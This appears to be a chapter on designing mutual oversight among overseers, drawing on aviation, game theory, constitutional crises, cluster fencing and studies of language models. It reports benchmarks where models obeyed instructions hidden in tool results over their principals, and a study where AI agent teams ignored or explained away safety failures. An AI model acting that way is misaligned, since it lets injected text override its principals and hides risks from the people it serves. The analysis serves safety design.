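A priority rule can rank overseers differently by subject. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) notes that authority to direct a task does not necessarily include authority to suspend or revoke it, and that priority applies only among instructions authorised for the operation and time in question. The charter could rank overseer A higher on the safety of the machines and overseer B higher on the quality of the data, so that each would prevail over the other on one subject.

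As with separate domains, one job can raise both subjects, so the charter also has to rank the subjects. If safety always comes first, A wins every dispute that it can describe as a matter of safety.

Varying rank by subject works better when the subjects are the overseers themselves. In version 4, B may switch A off while A rules that A stays on. The charter could rank the other overseer's ruling higher on each overseer's status. A could then keep itself on only while B had not ruled otherwise, and the same would apply to B. This removes the contradiction without ranking either overseer above the other overall, but it also removes most of the usefulness of an overseer's power to restore itself.

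The charter could instead rank the orders and leave the overseers equal, so that an order to stop overrides an order to start, no matter who gives it. Both overseers then share the veto from version 2, so each can still check the other. The known drawback is that a job may stay stopped when both want it to run.

So the objection works against a single ranking of overseers on all matters, but it doesn't show that every priority rule ends mutual oversight. The rule that stopping takes priority doesn't help when every option is a movement, as two aircraft crews found in 2002.

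### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were flying at 36,000 feet towards the same point over Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was watching the airspace alone while his colleague rested. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the two aircraft's collision warning systems, which coordinate by radio, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

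The Boeing's crew obeyed their warning system. The Tupolev's crew noticed that theirs contradicted the controller's instruction, but he repeated it and they kept descending. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

The Boeing and the Tupolev collided because one crew followed its warning system and the other followed the controller. Either authority could have kept the planes apart if both crews had followed it. If both had followed the warning systems, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. If both had followed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below it.

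Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation published its report in May 2004. It gave two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against their warning system's instructions. The bureau also blamed the international regulations on the warning system, and the national rules and company instructions based on them, which it found incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described obeying controllers as one of the most important ways to avoid a collision and the warning system as an additional aid. The crew therefore had some reason to think that the controller's instructions took priority over the warning system's.

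Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instructions and the other followed the warning system's.

The German investigators recommended a clear priority rule in October 2002, long before finishing their report. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation standards, changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow the warning system even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the manoeuvre is over. In Hohfeld's terms, the controller has a disability during that time.

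It makes sense to rank the warning system higher because the two devices choose opposite directions together, while a controller can't see their instructions on his screen and may not know that they have given any. Their priority also lasts only as long as the emergency. Engineers have since revised the system's program to make it better at reversing its instructions when one crew does the opposite of what it was told. An authority can therefore overrule others in an emergency and still answer to them afterwards.

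### How well language models follow a ranking

The Tupolev's crew had unclear rules. An AI agent may have a perfectly clear priority rule and still not follow it.

Developers usually rank instructions by source. The system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions, ranks above the user, and the user ranks above any text that a tool returns, such as a web page. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested whether 32 model configurations follow this ranking, using 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models upheld the operator's requirement against the user in 84.6 per cent of cases, and the user's task against instructions hidden in tool results in 69.6 per cent. Overall scores for individual models ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 per cent.

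The models complied 89.5 per cent of the time when the operator forbade one particular tool, but only 53.2 per cent when the operator forbade all tools. Firmer wording, such as an added instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule, raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 per cent on a matched set of cases.

Long rankings are much harder for models to follow than short ones. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 853 tasks in which each instruction carried a numbered rank, with up to twelve ranks in a task. Under the rules given in the prompt, the lower number won, and the later instruction won a tie. A typical coding task might contain three incompatible indentation rules, each with its own rank. To pass, a model had to satisfy every winning instruction and, in the coding tasks, write a working program.

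Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the thirteen models, passing 42.7 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 per cent, although OpenAI had reported over 99 per cent for GPT-5 on tests with two ranks. The strict marking explains part of the gap, since one mistake fails the whole task. But scores also fell when Zhang and colleagues varied the ranks and conflicts while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed. The drop from the easiest to the hardest version was 6.8 to 24.1 percentage points, depending on the model. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

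The form of the ranking affected the results too. GPT-5.4 scored 8.4 points lower on the coding tasks when the prompt used priority scores, where the higher number wins, instead of numbered ranks. For five of the six models tested, small changes to the priority scores that kept their order changed whether the model passed or failed on at least 8 per cent of the tasks. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding score from 15.5 to 60.9 per cent.

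Some failures to follow priority rules have little to do with ranking. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave models two competing tasks and found that, before further training, six models produced exactly the higher-ranked answer in only 9.7 to 55.0 per cent of cases. Among answers that matched neither task, the most common fault for most models was carrying out a task incorrectly. Choosing the wrong priority accounted for 6.2 per cent of these failures in one Google model, Gemma 4 12B.

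Without a declared ranking, models often treat the order of the text as a priority rule. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) analysed almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, keeping the wording of each instruction fixed and changing only its position, the type of message that carried it and its label. When two conflicting lines shared a message, models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that followed either one. When the same lines were in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63 per cent. Splitting instructions across messages can therefore shift a model from favouring the first towards favouring the last. The paper also tested declared priorities, and no model reliably followed even two ranks in 95 per cent of its usable replies.

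*Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (Pandey, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the case of A and B. Pandey gave an agent two sources of equal standing, a memory of the user's preferences and a file of standard procedures. In some of the 52 scenarios, one source authorised an action that the other forbade. Across 1,383 runs on three open-weight models, neither source consistently prevailed. When Pandey added a rule that the procedures take absolute precedence, the two stronger models still broke it in 3 to 10 per cent of cases. The smallest model moved away from the procedures in conflicts about facts and methods.

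A charter's author can avoid many of these errors by having an ordinary program apply the ranking, as AgentBound does, and giving the model only the instructions that win. Someone still has to recognise that two instructions conflict, which is easy for "run" and "stop" but harder for two paragraphs of prose. The program should also tell the losing overseer that its order was overridden, because otherwise the overseer has no reason to check whether the order is in force. In 89 per cent of Pandey's runs, the agent did not mention the contradiction.

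## Oversight through separate decision points

The fifth premise is that both rulings are in force at the same time. A charter can make it false by giving each decision to only one overseer and scheduling the decisions at different times. Suppose that at midnight B chooses whether tonight's job runs at full or half load, and at two o'clock A chooses whether to switch on the spare cooler. The machines overheat only if the job runs at full load with the cooler off. A can't change the load and B can't control the cooler, so their rulings never conflict. The charter also fixes the schedule, so neither gains by rushing to act first.

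This is still a form of mutual oversight, even though neither overseer can correct the other, because if the machines overheat, each of them had a chance to prevent it. B could have halved the load, which would have kept the machines cool whatever A did later, and A could have switched on the cooler. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) builds a theory of oversight on such chances.

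### Responsibility as a missed chance

The theory describes a decision process as a graph. Its points are decisions and endings, and its arrows show which point can follow which. Some endings are marked as harmful, and at most one agent controls each decision. The other definitions are:

- A strategy tells an agent which arrow to take at every decision it controls.
- A strategy avoids harm from a given point if an agent that follows it from there will never reach a harmful ending, whatever the others do.
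- An agent is responsible for a harmful ending if, at some point on the path actually taken, it had a strategy that would have avoided harm from there.
- A process has k-oversight if at least k agents are responsible whenever it ends in harm.

The definition of responsibility comes from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed this principle in 1969 and gave examples in which it fails, but it suits someone writing a charter, who needs to know who will be able to stop a disaster.

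Mohsen and Naumov illustrate the theory with six factories around three lakes. The factories act in order, from F1 to F6, and each must dump one load of pollutant into one of the two lakes it can reach.

| Factories | Lakes they can reach |
|---|---|
| F1 and F4 | 1 or 2 |
| F2 and F5 | 2 or 3 |
| F3 and F6 | 3 or 1 |

Four factories can reach each lake, and its fish die only if all four use it. An outcome counts as harmful if the fish in any lake die, which happens in 12 of the 64 possible combinations of choices.

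Suppose an agent called Pink controls F1, F2 and F3, and an agent called Purple controls F4, F5 and F6. Pink can put one load in each lake. Only two of Purple's factories can reach any given lake, so no lake will get more than three loads. Purple can also put one load in each lake, and since Pink can't have put more than two in any of them, the limit is again three. Each agent can therefore keep every lake safe alone, and if any fish die, both are responsible. (Purple moves second, which gives it a better option. It can send each of its factories to the lake that Pink's matching factory avoided, leaving exactly two loads in every lake.)

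Pink and Purple guard against each other's errors, yet neither can cancel, block or even comment on the other's decisions. Like the two stop buttons in version 2, their powers pass the test for joint exercise because both agents can force the same thing, a safe outcome. The stop buttons applied to a single decision, but here each agent protects the lakes through its own decisions, so a pump operator never receives two orders.

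Two-oversight protects the lakes against one rogue agent, because a harmful ending requires both agents to miss their chance to prevent it. In general, k-oversight protects against up to k − 1 rogue agents, even if they work together.

### How many agents can share the oversight

Adding agents does not always add protection. Mohsen and Naumov consider three agents, who control F1 and F4, F2 and F5, and F3 and F6 respectively. If the first three factories spread their loads evenly, no lake can die. Otherwise one lake has two loads, and two of the remaining factories can reach it. Different agents control those two factories, and either agent can save the lake. This is still only two-oversight, which Pink and Purple achieved without a third agent.

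Their main theorem shows more generally that whenever some way of distributing control over the decisions achieves k-oversight, k agents are enough to achieve it. At least k are needed if harm is possible at all.

The proof gives each point in the graph a number, which is roughly how many avoidable mistakes separate it from disaster:

1. Give 0 to every harmful ending and to every decision from which harm has become inevitable.
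2. Give 1 to every remaining decision with an arrow to a point numbered 0. Also give 1 to any decision from which the process is now bound to reach a point numbered 0 or 1.
3. Continue in the same way with 2, 3 and so on until no more points get a number.
4. Harm can't be reached from the points that are left, so give them infinity.

The highest k that any distribution can achieve is the number at the start of the process, or the lowest such number if there are several possible starts. A distribution achieves this k by giving agent 1 every decision numbered 1, agent 2 every decision numbered 2, and so on up to k. One step can lower the number by at most one, so any path to harm must include a step from 2 to 1. Agent 2 controls the decision at that step and could have taken an arrow that didn't lower the number, because every decision has at least one. The same argument applies to every other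 agent, so each of them could have prevented the harm alone.

For the six factories the starting number is 3. Mohsen and Naumov stop at two-oversight in this example, but three agents can do better if they divide the factories differently:

- The agent with F2 and F3 waits for F1's choice and then completes an even spread over the three lakes.
- The agent with F4 and F5 sends F4 to the lake that F1 avoided and F5 to the lake that F2 avoided. Every lake depends on one of these pairs, so none can get all four loads.
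- The agent with F1 and F6 sends F1 to lake 1, which saves lake 2. Later it sends F6 to the lake that F3 avoided, which saves the other two.

Each of the three agents can protect every lake without help, so the lakes now survive even if two go rogue. The earlier team also had three agents with the same powers over the same pumps, and it was less safe only because control of the factories was divided differently. No arrangement can give four-oversight.

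An older example with three factories shows a limit of the method. F1, F2 and F3 can reach the same lakes as before, but now two loads are enough to kill the fish. Suppose F1 uses lake 1. If F2 then uses lake 3, F3 must use lake 3 or lake 1, and either choice kills the fish there. If F1 instead uses lake 2, F2 can kill the fish there immediately. In both cases, one mistake by F2 is enough to cause fish to die, so the starting number is 1 and two-oversight is impossible.

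We can also check this directly. Suppose F1 uses lake 1 and F2 then makes its mistake. At most two agents can be responsible: the one that made F2's choice, and the one that chose for F1, if it would also have controlled F2's choice after lake 2. For these to be different agents, the agent that controls F1 must control F2's choice after lake 2 but not after lake 1. If F1 instead uses lake 2, the same reasoning requires that agent to control F2's choice after lake 1 but not after lake 2. No distribution of control can satisfy both requirements.

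Even one-oversight depends on how the factories are assigned to agents. If each factory has its own agent and F2 makes its mistake after F1 uses lake 1, nobody is responsible, because even if F2 had used lake 2, F3 might have used lake 1 and killed the fish anyway. Putting F2 and F3 under one agent closes this "responsibility gap". Mohsen and Naumov also discuss a notion of responsibility that would blame F2 for removing the last safe outcome. Only one agent can ever do that, so this notion can't describe agents who back each other up.

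The numbering takes polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size, but the graph can be enormous. A tree of thirty successive yes-or-no decisions has more than a billion endings. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) instead studies processes described by a compact logical formula, in which each agent acts once in a fixed order. It shows that, under standard assumptions about computing, even checking whether such a process has a responsibility gap has no efficient general method. This is a reason for a charter's author to keep the number of decision points small.

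### Agreeing on what counts as harm

The theory takes the list of harmful endings as given, and that list can change who is responsible. Suppose that in the three-factory example only dead fish in lake 2 counted as harm. If F1 and F2 both used that lake, both would be responsible because each could have used its other lake, even though that might have killed the fish elsewhere. Mohsen and Naumov avoid this problem by counting dead fish in any lake as harm.

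Overseers with different concerns may not agree on a list of harmful outcomes. On the night of the cooling failure, A feared for the machines and B feared missing the deadline. If both losses count as harm, every ending was harmful, the number at the start was 0, and nobody was responsible for anything. If only one counts, whoever wrote the list has already decided the dispute between A and B. Separate decision points help overseers who want to avoid the same disaster and might make mistakes, but they help much less when overseers disagree about what a disaster is.

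A safeguard against one error can remove protection against the opposite error. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses the launch rule for American Minuteman II missiles as an example. The President must order the launch, and two officers must then simultaneously turn keys that are 12 feet apart. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, because any of them could have stopped it. If the country is under attack and the missiles stay in their silos, nobody is responsible, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

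Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone can see all earlier moves, and every yes and every no must have someone responsible for it, then every path must include a point at which one agent can force either answer. They call this an "elected dictatorship" because different paths may lead to different dictators. So anyone who fears wrongly stopping a job as much as wrongly running it can't rely on shared checks alone. At some point in the night one overseer must have full control of the decision, though it need not be the same overseer every night.

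### Having a chance and taking it

An overseer may have a safe move and not know which one it is. In another example from Naumov and Tao, Alice holds out a long straw and a short one, and Bob picks one without seeing which is which. One of his choices would avoid the bad result, but it would be odd to blame him for picking the other. They therefore hold an agent responsible only if it knew which strategy would prevent the result. At the computing centre, A can be expected to switch on the cooler only if it knows at two o'clock that B chose full load, or if it switches the cooler on every night.

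An overseer may also know what to do but leave it to somebody else. Mohsen and Naumov recommend two-oversight, but Jiang and Naumov had earlier treated the same arrangement as a defect called "diffusion of responsibility". For example, if either of two factories could save a river, each may pollute it and blame the other. The mathematics can't determine which description is right, because that depends on how the agents behave when they know that someone else could act.

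Some evidence suggests that dividing work among AI agents can make the result less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers running on the same model. Each built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The task set a safety goal of catching at least 95 per cent of cases and a cost goal that was incompatible with it. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the assembled program and more likely to ignore problems they noticed, explain them away or treat them as someone else's job.

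In a variant close to peer oversight, every programmer was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, no matter whose part of the program caused it. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anybody's files, which this report calls a power to override.

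These teams had not been designed for k-oversight, and their members were trading safety against cost rather than avoiding an agreed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues stress that they measure behaviour, while Naumov and Tao analyse who could have prevented an outcome. Still, Srinivasan and colleagues' results are evidence against assuming that an agent will prevent an outcome just because it can.

### Guarding the guardians

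The graph also assumes that everyone makes only the moves its arrows show. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (Hurwicz, 2007) distinguishes the game that the rules describe from the "true game", which includes illegal moves. At a Nash equilibrium, nobody gains by switching to another legal move, but someone may gain by cheating. For example, Pink might bribe the operator of Purple's pumps, which no arrow represents. Someone has to make cheating less attractive than obeying the rules, and that person may need oversight too.

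Hurwicz doubted that this regress of guardians has to be endless. Some rules need no guardian, as when spikes slash the tyres of anyone who leaves a car park by the wrong exit. He also thought that a few officials, whom he called "intervenors", sincerely want the rules to work and have the standing to influence others. Voters can act as guardians of the last resort by removing officials who tolerate corruption. Self-interest can help as well. In one case he describes, officials advanced their own careers by exposing a chain of bribes with a sting operation.

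Hurwicz also imagined a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. The guards' powers don't conflict, because watching doesn't void anything, whereas three overseers who void each other's orders in a ring leave the operator with no consistent answer. But the circle works only if being watched makes a guard behave. Hurwicz assumes it does, though a guard who finds watching tedious may neglect it.

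### Paying a monitor to look

Rahman (2010), in *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?*, asks how to motivate a monitor when checking takes effort and nobody else can see what the monitor saw. Suppose Ann owns a restaurant and pays Bob to check each night whether the cash in the till matches the bills. Bob can skip the check if his wage is fixed, and if he gets a bonus for finding a mismatch, he can report one without looking. Under Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights and pays Bob only if his report fits what she did, so he has to count the cash to know what to report.

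The same idea works when the monitor watches another person, except that the employer now sometimes secretly asks that person to misbehave. Suppose A must check whether B has tested its data, and each check costs A $10 worth of effort. One night in five, the centre's director secretly tells B to skip the test. A earns $15 for correctly reporting that B ran the test, $60 for correctly reporting that B skipped it, and nothing for a wrong report.

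| What A does | Average pay | Cost of effort | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks and reports the truth | $24 | $10 | $14 |
| Doesn't check and always reports a test | $12 | $0 | $12 |
| Doesn't check and always reports a skipped test | $12 | $0 | $12 |

A does best by checking. B gets paid on ordinary nights only if A confirms the test, so B does best by running it. (The payments follow Rahman's formula but are slightly larger, because his payments leave the monitor indifferent between checking and guessing.) B must occasionally skip a test, because otherwise A could report a test every night without looking, and B would soon notice.

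Employers already do this. American airport security superimposes images of bombs on inspectors' X-ray screens, and shops send in mystery shoppers.

Rahman also shows why the monitor doesn't need a monitor, who would in turn need another. Suppose A finds a shortcut. If the shortcut would ever change the pattern of A's reports, the director can create the situation in which it does and withhold A's pay. If it never would, A catches B just as well with the shortcut as with the full check, so nobody needs to prevent it. A might then take a shortcut within the shortcut, but A has a finite number of options, so this must eventually stop, and whatever A ends up doing still catches B.

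One drawback of the scheme is that the centre loses real work when B skips a test, although a harmless secret instruction would do just as well if A could detect whether B had followed it. Making skipped tests rarer raises the payment A needs for reporting one correctly, to about $1,200 if B skips one test in a hundred. A and B can also defeat the scheme by talking, since A doesn't need to check if B reveals what the director asked for. Rahman points out that they might still choose to ignore such messages, but concedes that with one worker and one monitor he can't prevent the monitor from buying the information.

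The larger difficulty for two equal overseers is that neither can run the scheme. If B set its own secret tests, it would do better to ignore its own instructions and avoid paying A. If A were in charge and paid B with its own money, it would have no reason to confirm that B had done the work. They need an honest third party to send the secret requests. Rahman describes a version with two workers and a monitor in which all payments are made among those three. The party sending the requests then spends no money and has no financial reason to lie, though it could still tell a favoured overseer which nights are tests.

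## Overseers that can remove each other

In version 3, A decides whether B is on and B decides whether A is on. They rule at the same moment, and both keep their authority until both have ruled. Many real arrangements lack that safeguard. Two orders that void each other leave the operator unsure which to follow, but if a removal takes effect at once, the first valid one settles the matter, because any later ruling by the removed overseer is void. Each overseer may therefore have a reason to remove the other first.

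### The removal game

Suppose A and B must each decide whether to wait or to remove the other, without knowing what the other will do. If both wait, the centre keeps two working overseers, which is worth 3 to each. If only one removes the other, it gets 2 for carrying on alone and the removed overseer gets 0. If each removes the other, both lose office but neither falls under the other's sole control, so each gets 1.

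| | B waits | B removes A |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
| A removes B | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Let p be the probability, in A's opinion, that B will wait. On average A gets:

- 3p from waiting
- 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p from removing B

Waiting is at least as good as acting if 3p ≥ 1 + p, which means p ≥ 1/2. The same holds for B, so there are two pure-strategy equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both act. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Each overseer would rather keep the other than be alone, yet each may remove the other only because it fears being removed first. A rumour could be enough to push p below 1/2.

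If the remover's payoff is r instead of 2, removing B gives A an average of rp + (1 − p). So for r below 4, waiting is at least as good as removing B only if p ≥ 1/(4 − r).

| Remover's payoff, r | Lowest p at which waiting is best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| Above 3 | None |

When r is above 3, removing the other overseer is better whatever the other does. If B waits, A gets r by removing B and 3 by waiting. If B acts, A gets 1 by removing B and 0 by waiting. This is the prisoner's dilemma that version 3 can produce, and promises are useless in it. When r is below 3, a believable promise to wait can help a lot, because it raises p and neither side then wants to break it.

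Besides the prize, A has another reason to strike. If B strikes, A gets 0 by waiting and 1 by striking back. If these two payoffs were equal, waiting would be best at any p above zero, as long as r stayed below 3. So a charter's author can reduce the danger by making removal less rewarding or by protecting an overseer that waits.

### Peru, 30 September 2019

Peru's 1993 constitution gives the president and Congress powers against each other. Article 134 lets the president dissolve Congress if it has censured or denied confidence to two cabinets. Article 114 lets Congress suspend a president who is temporarily incapacitated. Both sides used these powers on the same evening. In *Peru's Political Standoff*, Sonneland likens this to a shootout in which both sides drew at once.

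Congress had refused its confidence to one cabinet in September 2017, under the previous president. Two years later it was about to choose replacements for six of the seven judges on the Constitutional Tribunal, and the government of President Martín Vizcarra complained that the process was rushed and secretive. The Tribunal's own later judgment, Tribunal Constitucional's *Caso sobre la disolución del Congreso de la República* (2020), gives the times:

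- 11:45: The prime minister asks Congress for its confidence in a bill to reform the selection of judges. He also wants the current selection halted, and tells members to refuse confidence if they mean to continue with it.
- 13:35: Congress, having put off the request, elects one new judge.
- 17:41: Vizcarra announces on television that he is dissolving Congress. By then Congress has voted to grant confidence, by 50 votes to 31 with 13 abstentions.

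About two hours later, 86 of the 130 members voted to suspend Vizcarra for a year, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Peru President Vizcarra dissolves Congress, calls fresh elections*. That was one vote short of the two-thirds needed to remove him permanently. Congress then swore in the vice-president, Mercedes Aráoz, as acting president. Congress's legal case for the suspension was also weak. Article 114 is generally taken to cover a president who is physically unable to serve, but the motion cited problems such as childhood malnutrition and slow economic growth.

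The police obeyed Vizcarra. MercoPress (2019) reported that they kept legislators out of the building, although some 20 were already inside and refused to leave. Aráoz resigned the following night. According to Andina's *Peru* (2019), she believed the minimum conditions for doing the job did not exist.

On 14 January 2020 the Tribunal Constitucional upheld the dissolution by four votes to three. It accepted that Congress normally grants or refuses confidence by voting, but held that in exceptional cases Congress's conduct can amount to a refusal. The prime minister had asked Congress to accept a bill and to halt the selection. Congress accepted the bill in an afternoon vote, but it had already rejected the other request by continuing the selection. This was the second refusal of confidence, so Article 134 applied.

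The court then had to decide when the dissolution took effect. Under Peru's constitution, a president's act is void unless a minister countersigns it, and the refusal of confidence had just brought down the cabinet. The judges reasoned that if Vizcarra had needed to swear in new ministers first, Congress could have suspended or removed him before he could dissolve it. They therefore dated the dissolution from the television address and held that the signature on that day's decree validated it retroactively, so Congress's later suspension of Vizcarra had no effect.

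This keeps the president's power to dissolve Congress usable when each side is racing to remove the other, but Congress could make the same argument for its power to suspend the president. Suspension needs a debate and a vote, so a president who can dissolve Congress with a speech can always act first. The judges therefore could not protect one power without weakening the other.

Urviola Hani (2020), a former president of the Tribunal, objected that no constitutional rule allows anyone to infer a decision of Congress from its conduct. Marianella Ledesma, one of the judges in the majority, based her answer on the wording of Article 134, which refers only to Congress having "denied its confidence", while other articles use the word "express" where they require a formal act. Ledesma's reading is reasonable, but it lets the president be the first to judge whether the condition for using his own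 power has been met.

A court can correct the president later if it rules quickly enough. This court ruled 106 days after the dissolution and 12 days before the election of a new Congress. Its judges also had a personal stake, because six of them would have lost their seats if the selection of new judges had gone ahead, though two of those six dissented. Under a more recent rule quoted in Tribunal Constitucional's *Expediente 0004-2024-CC/TC* (2025), a claim about conflicting powers counts as unfounded unless five judges agree on a judgment. A dissolution would now stand even if four of the seven judges found it unlawful, so the rule favours whoever acted first.

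However, an overseer that acts first can still be removed. On 7 December 2022, President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced that he was dissolving Congress, hours before it was due to vote on removing him. He did not have the two refusals of confidence that the constitution requires for a dissolution. Congress met anyway and removed him with 101 votes, and the police arrested him the same day.

### Ecuador's mutual dissolution

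Ecuador's 2008 constitution tries to remove the advantage of acting first. Article 148 lets the president dissolve the National Assembly, and Article 130 lets two-thirds of the Assembly remove the president. The grounds for both include a severe political crisis with internal unrest. Whichever side acts, the electoral council has seven days to call elections for both the presidency and the Assembly, an arrangement Ecuadorians call *muerte cruzada* (roughly "mutual death"). The winners serve only the rest of the current terms.

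In the removal game, this rule gives every outcome except mutual waiting the same value, say 1 each. If the other side waits with probability p, waiting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p, and removing the other is worth 1. Waiting is therefore better unless the other side is certain to act, when both choices are worth the same. If both sides value a working government more than an early election, neither needs to fear that the other will act first.

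President Guillermo Lasso first used the rule in May 2023, during the kind of race it was meant to prevent. He was on trial before the Assembly over alleged embezzlement, which he denied. According to Primicias' *De madrugada, Lasso cesó a la Asamblea y se jugó la última*, the Assembly adjourned at 10 p.m. on 16 May, expecting to hear 30 more members the next day. Lasso then signed Presidencia de la República del Ecuador's *Decreto Ejecutivo No. 741* (2023), which dissolved the Assembly. The decree took effect in the early hours, and police blocked the entrance in the morning.

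But the Assembly also had an ordinary power of impeachment, which removes the president and leaves the members in their seats. Removing him needed 92 of the 137 votes, and 88 members had voted the week before to go ahead with the trial. Using the same payoffs, suppose Lasso would get 3 if the Assembly let him stay, 0 if it removed him alone and 1 if he dissolved it first. If he thinks his chance of survival is p, waiting is worth 3p to him, so he should wait only if p is at least one third. That threshold is lower than one half, but a president who expected to lose the vote still had good reason to dissolve the Assembly first.

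The Assembly lost its powers at once, while Lasso stayed in office until his successor, Daniel Noboa, took over in November. Before then, Lasso could issue urgent economic laws by decree, subject to review by the Constitutional Court, and La Página reported that he issued the first on the day of the dissolution. Opponents filed at least five challenges to the dissolution, according to Primicias' *Qué pasó en Ecuador tras la muerte cruzada*. The court declined to hear them because it had no authority to review the president's judgment that there was a severe crisis.

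For six months the president governed without an elected body to check him. A president with little hope of re-election may value those months more than the removal game assumes. A more balanced version would remove both sides from office on the same day and leave a caretaker in charge.

### Two computers that can switch each other off

Companies often run an important service on a pair of computers so that one can take over if the other fails. On many such pairs, a program called Corosync tracks which machines are in contact, and another called Pacemaker decides where the service runs. If contact stops, neither machine can tell whether the other has crashed or only their connection has failed. If both keep writing to the same data, they may corrupt it or end up with two conflicting versions, a condition called split-brain. Each machine therefore makes sure the other is off before taking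 over, a step called fencing, which is usually done through a remotely controlled power switch.

In fencing, unlike in the removal game, the designers want a removal to happen. Once the machines lose contact, the worst result is that both continue and the best is that exactly one does, so the problem is how to get only one removal.

When only the connection has failed, both machines are healthy and each tries to fence the other. Normally the faster one wins. But LINBIT, a company that supports such clusters, warns that both commands may get through, which leaves both machines off and the service down. Alteeve's *The 2-Node Myth* describes another danger, the fence loop. The slower machine loses the race and restarts. It still can't reach its partner, so it fences the partner and takes over. The partner restarts and does the same, and this continues until somebody repairs the connection.

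The usual remedy for mutual shutdown is to make one machine wait before it tries to shut down the other. The delay can be random, or an administrator can set it so that the same machine always goes first. Pacemaker can also delay attempts to shut down the machine running the more important services, which makes that machine more likely to survive.

In larger clusters, machines may act only if they belong to a group with more than half of the votes, called a quorum. A majority of two is two, so an ordinary quorum would require both machines in a pair to be alive at all times, according to Corosync's *votequorum.5*. The service would then stop if either machine failed, and having a spare would be pointless. Corosync's setting for pairs lowers the quorum to one vote. It also switches on "wait for all", which prevents a machine that has just started from acting until it has seen the other.

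This rule stops the fence loop. According to LINBIT's *Startup Behavior of a Two-node Pacemaker Cluster*, a machine that restarts without contact with its partner has no quorum, so it neither fences its partner nor starts any services. Once the two have made contact, either can continue alone if it loses the other again. However, both must be up together at least once. If a power cut destroys one machine, the other restarts and waits until an administrator checks that the destroyed machine is off and cancels the rule by hand.

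A third vote avoids some of these difficulties. A small extra computer that doesn't run the service can hold this vote, which makes two votes a majority. If the pair lose contact, the extra computer votes for one of them and the other has to stop. An administrator who doesn't want a third computer can use a fixed tie-breaker instead. Red Hat's *Cluster Quorum* notes that "wait for all" no longer switches on automatically when a pair has a voting device or a tie-breaker.

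A majority can also remove working machines. In an example from the Corosync manual, eight machines are starting up. As soon as five are in contact, they have a quorum and fence the other three, which just haven't joined yet. "Wait for all" prevents this too.

### Losing authority and losing ability

When Vizcarra dissolved Congress, its members lost their authority to legislate, but about 20 of them could still meet in the chamber. A fenced computer, by contrast, loses all ability to act. *Aligning Institutional Power and Operational Ability* (Marino, Sileno and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that tracks loss of authority and loss of ability separately.

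The model has two layers. The first is a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens stand for available resources. An action is possible only if the tokens it needs are present, and performing it can use up some tokens and create others. The second is a list of each agent's current powers and duties, with a policy that adds or deletes entries whenever certain actions occur.

In their example an owner leaves goods with a broker, who has a power to sell them. The owner can end the arrangement, and if the broker goes bankrupt, a creditor can seize the goods. Marino and colleagues apply two tests to every situation that can arise:

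- Grounded: for every power or duty on the list, there is some action covered by it that the holder can perform now or might be able to perform later.
- Legitimate: every agent has a power that covers each action it can perform now.

The example can fail in three ways. If the broker sells the goods and the policy doesn't delete the power to sell, the broker keeps an "ungrounded power" to sell goods it no longer has. If the creditor seizes the goods after the owner has told the broker to sell them, the broker has a duty it can't fulfil. If the broker goes bankrupt and loses the power to sell but still holds the goods, it has an "illegitimate ability" to hand them to a buyer.

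Marino and colleagues prove that changing the policy never changes what anyone can do, because the policy only edits the list and no action in the Petri net depends on the list. Removing an illegitimate ability therefore requires taking away the means of acting, while removing an ungrounded power requires a rule that deletes it from the list. In their repaired example, bankruptcy uses up the token that stands for the broker's mandate, and the policy deletes the power in the same step.

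Another way to pass both tests is to authorise agents to do whatever they already can and to give them the means to do whatever they are authorised to do. Marino and colleagues rule this out unless there is an independent reason for it, because it could turn a design fault into official policy.

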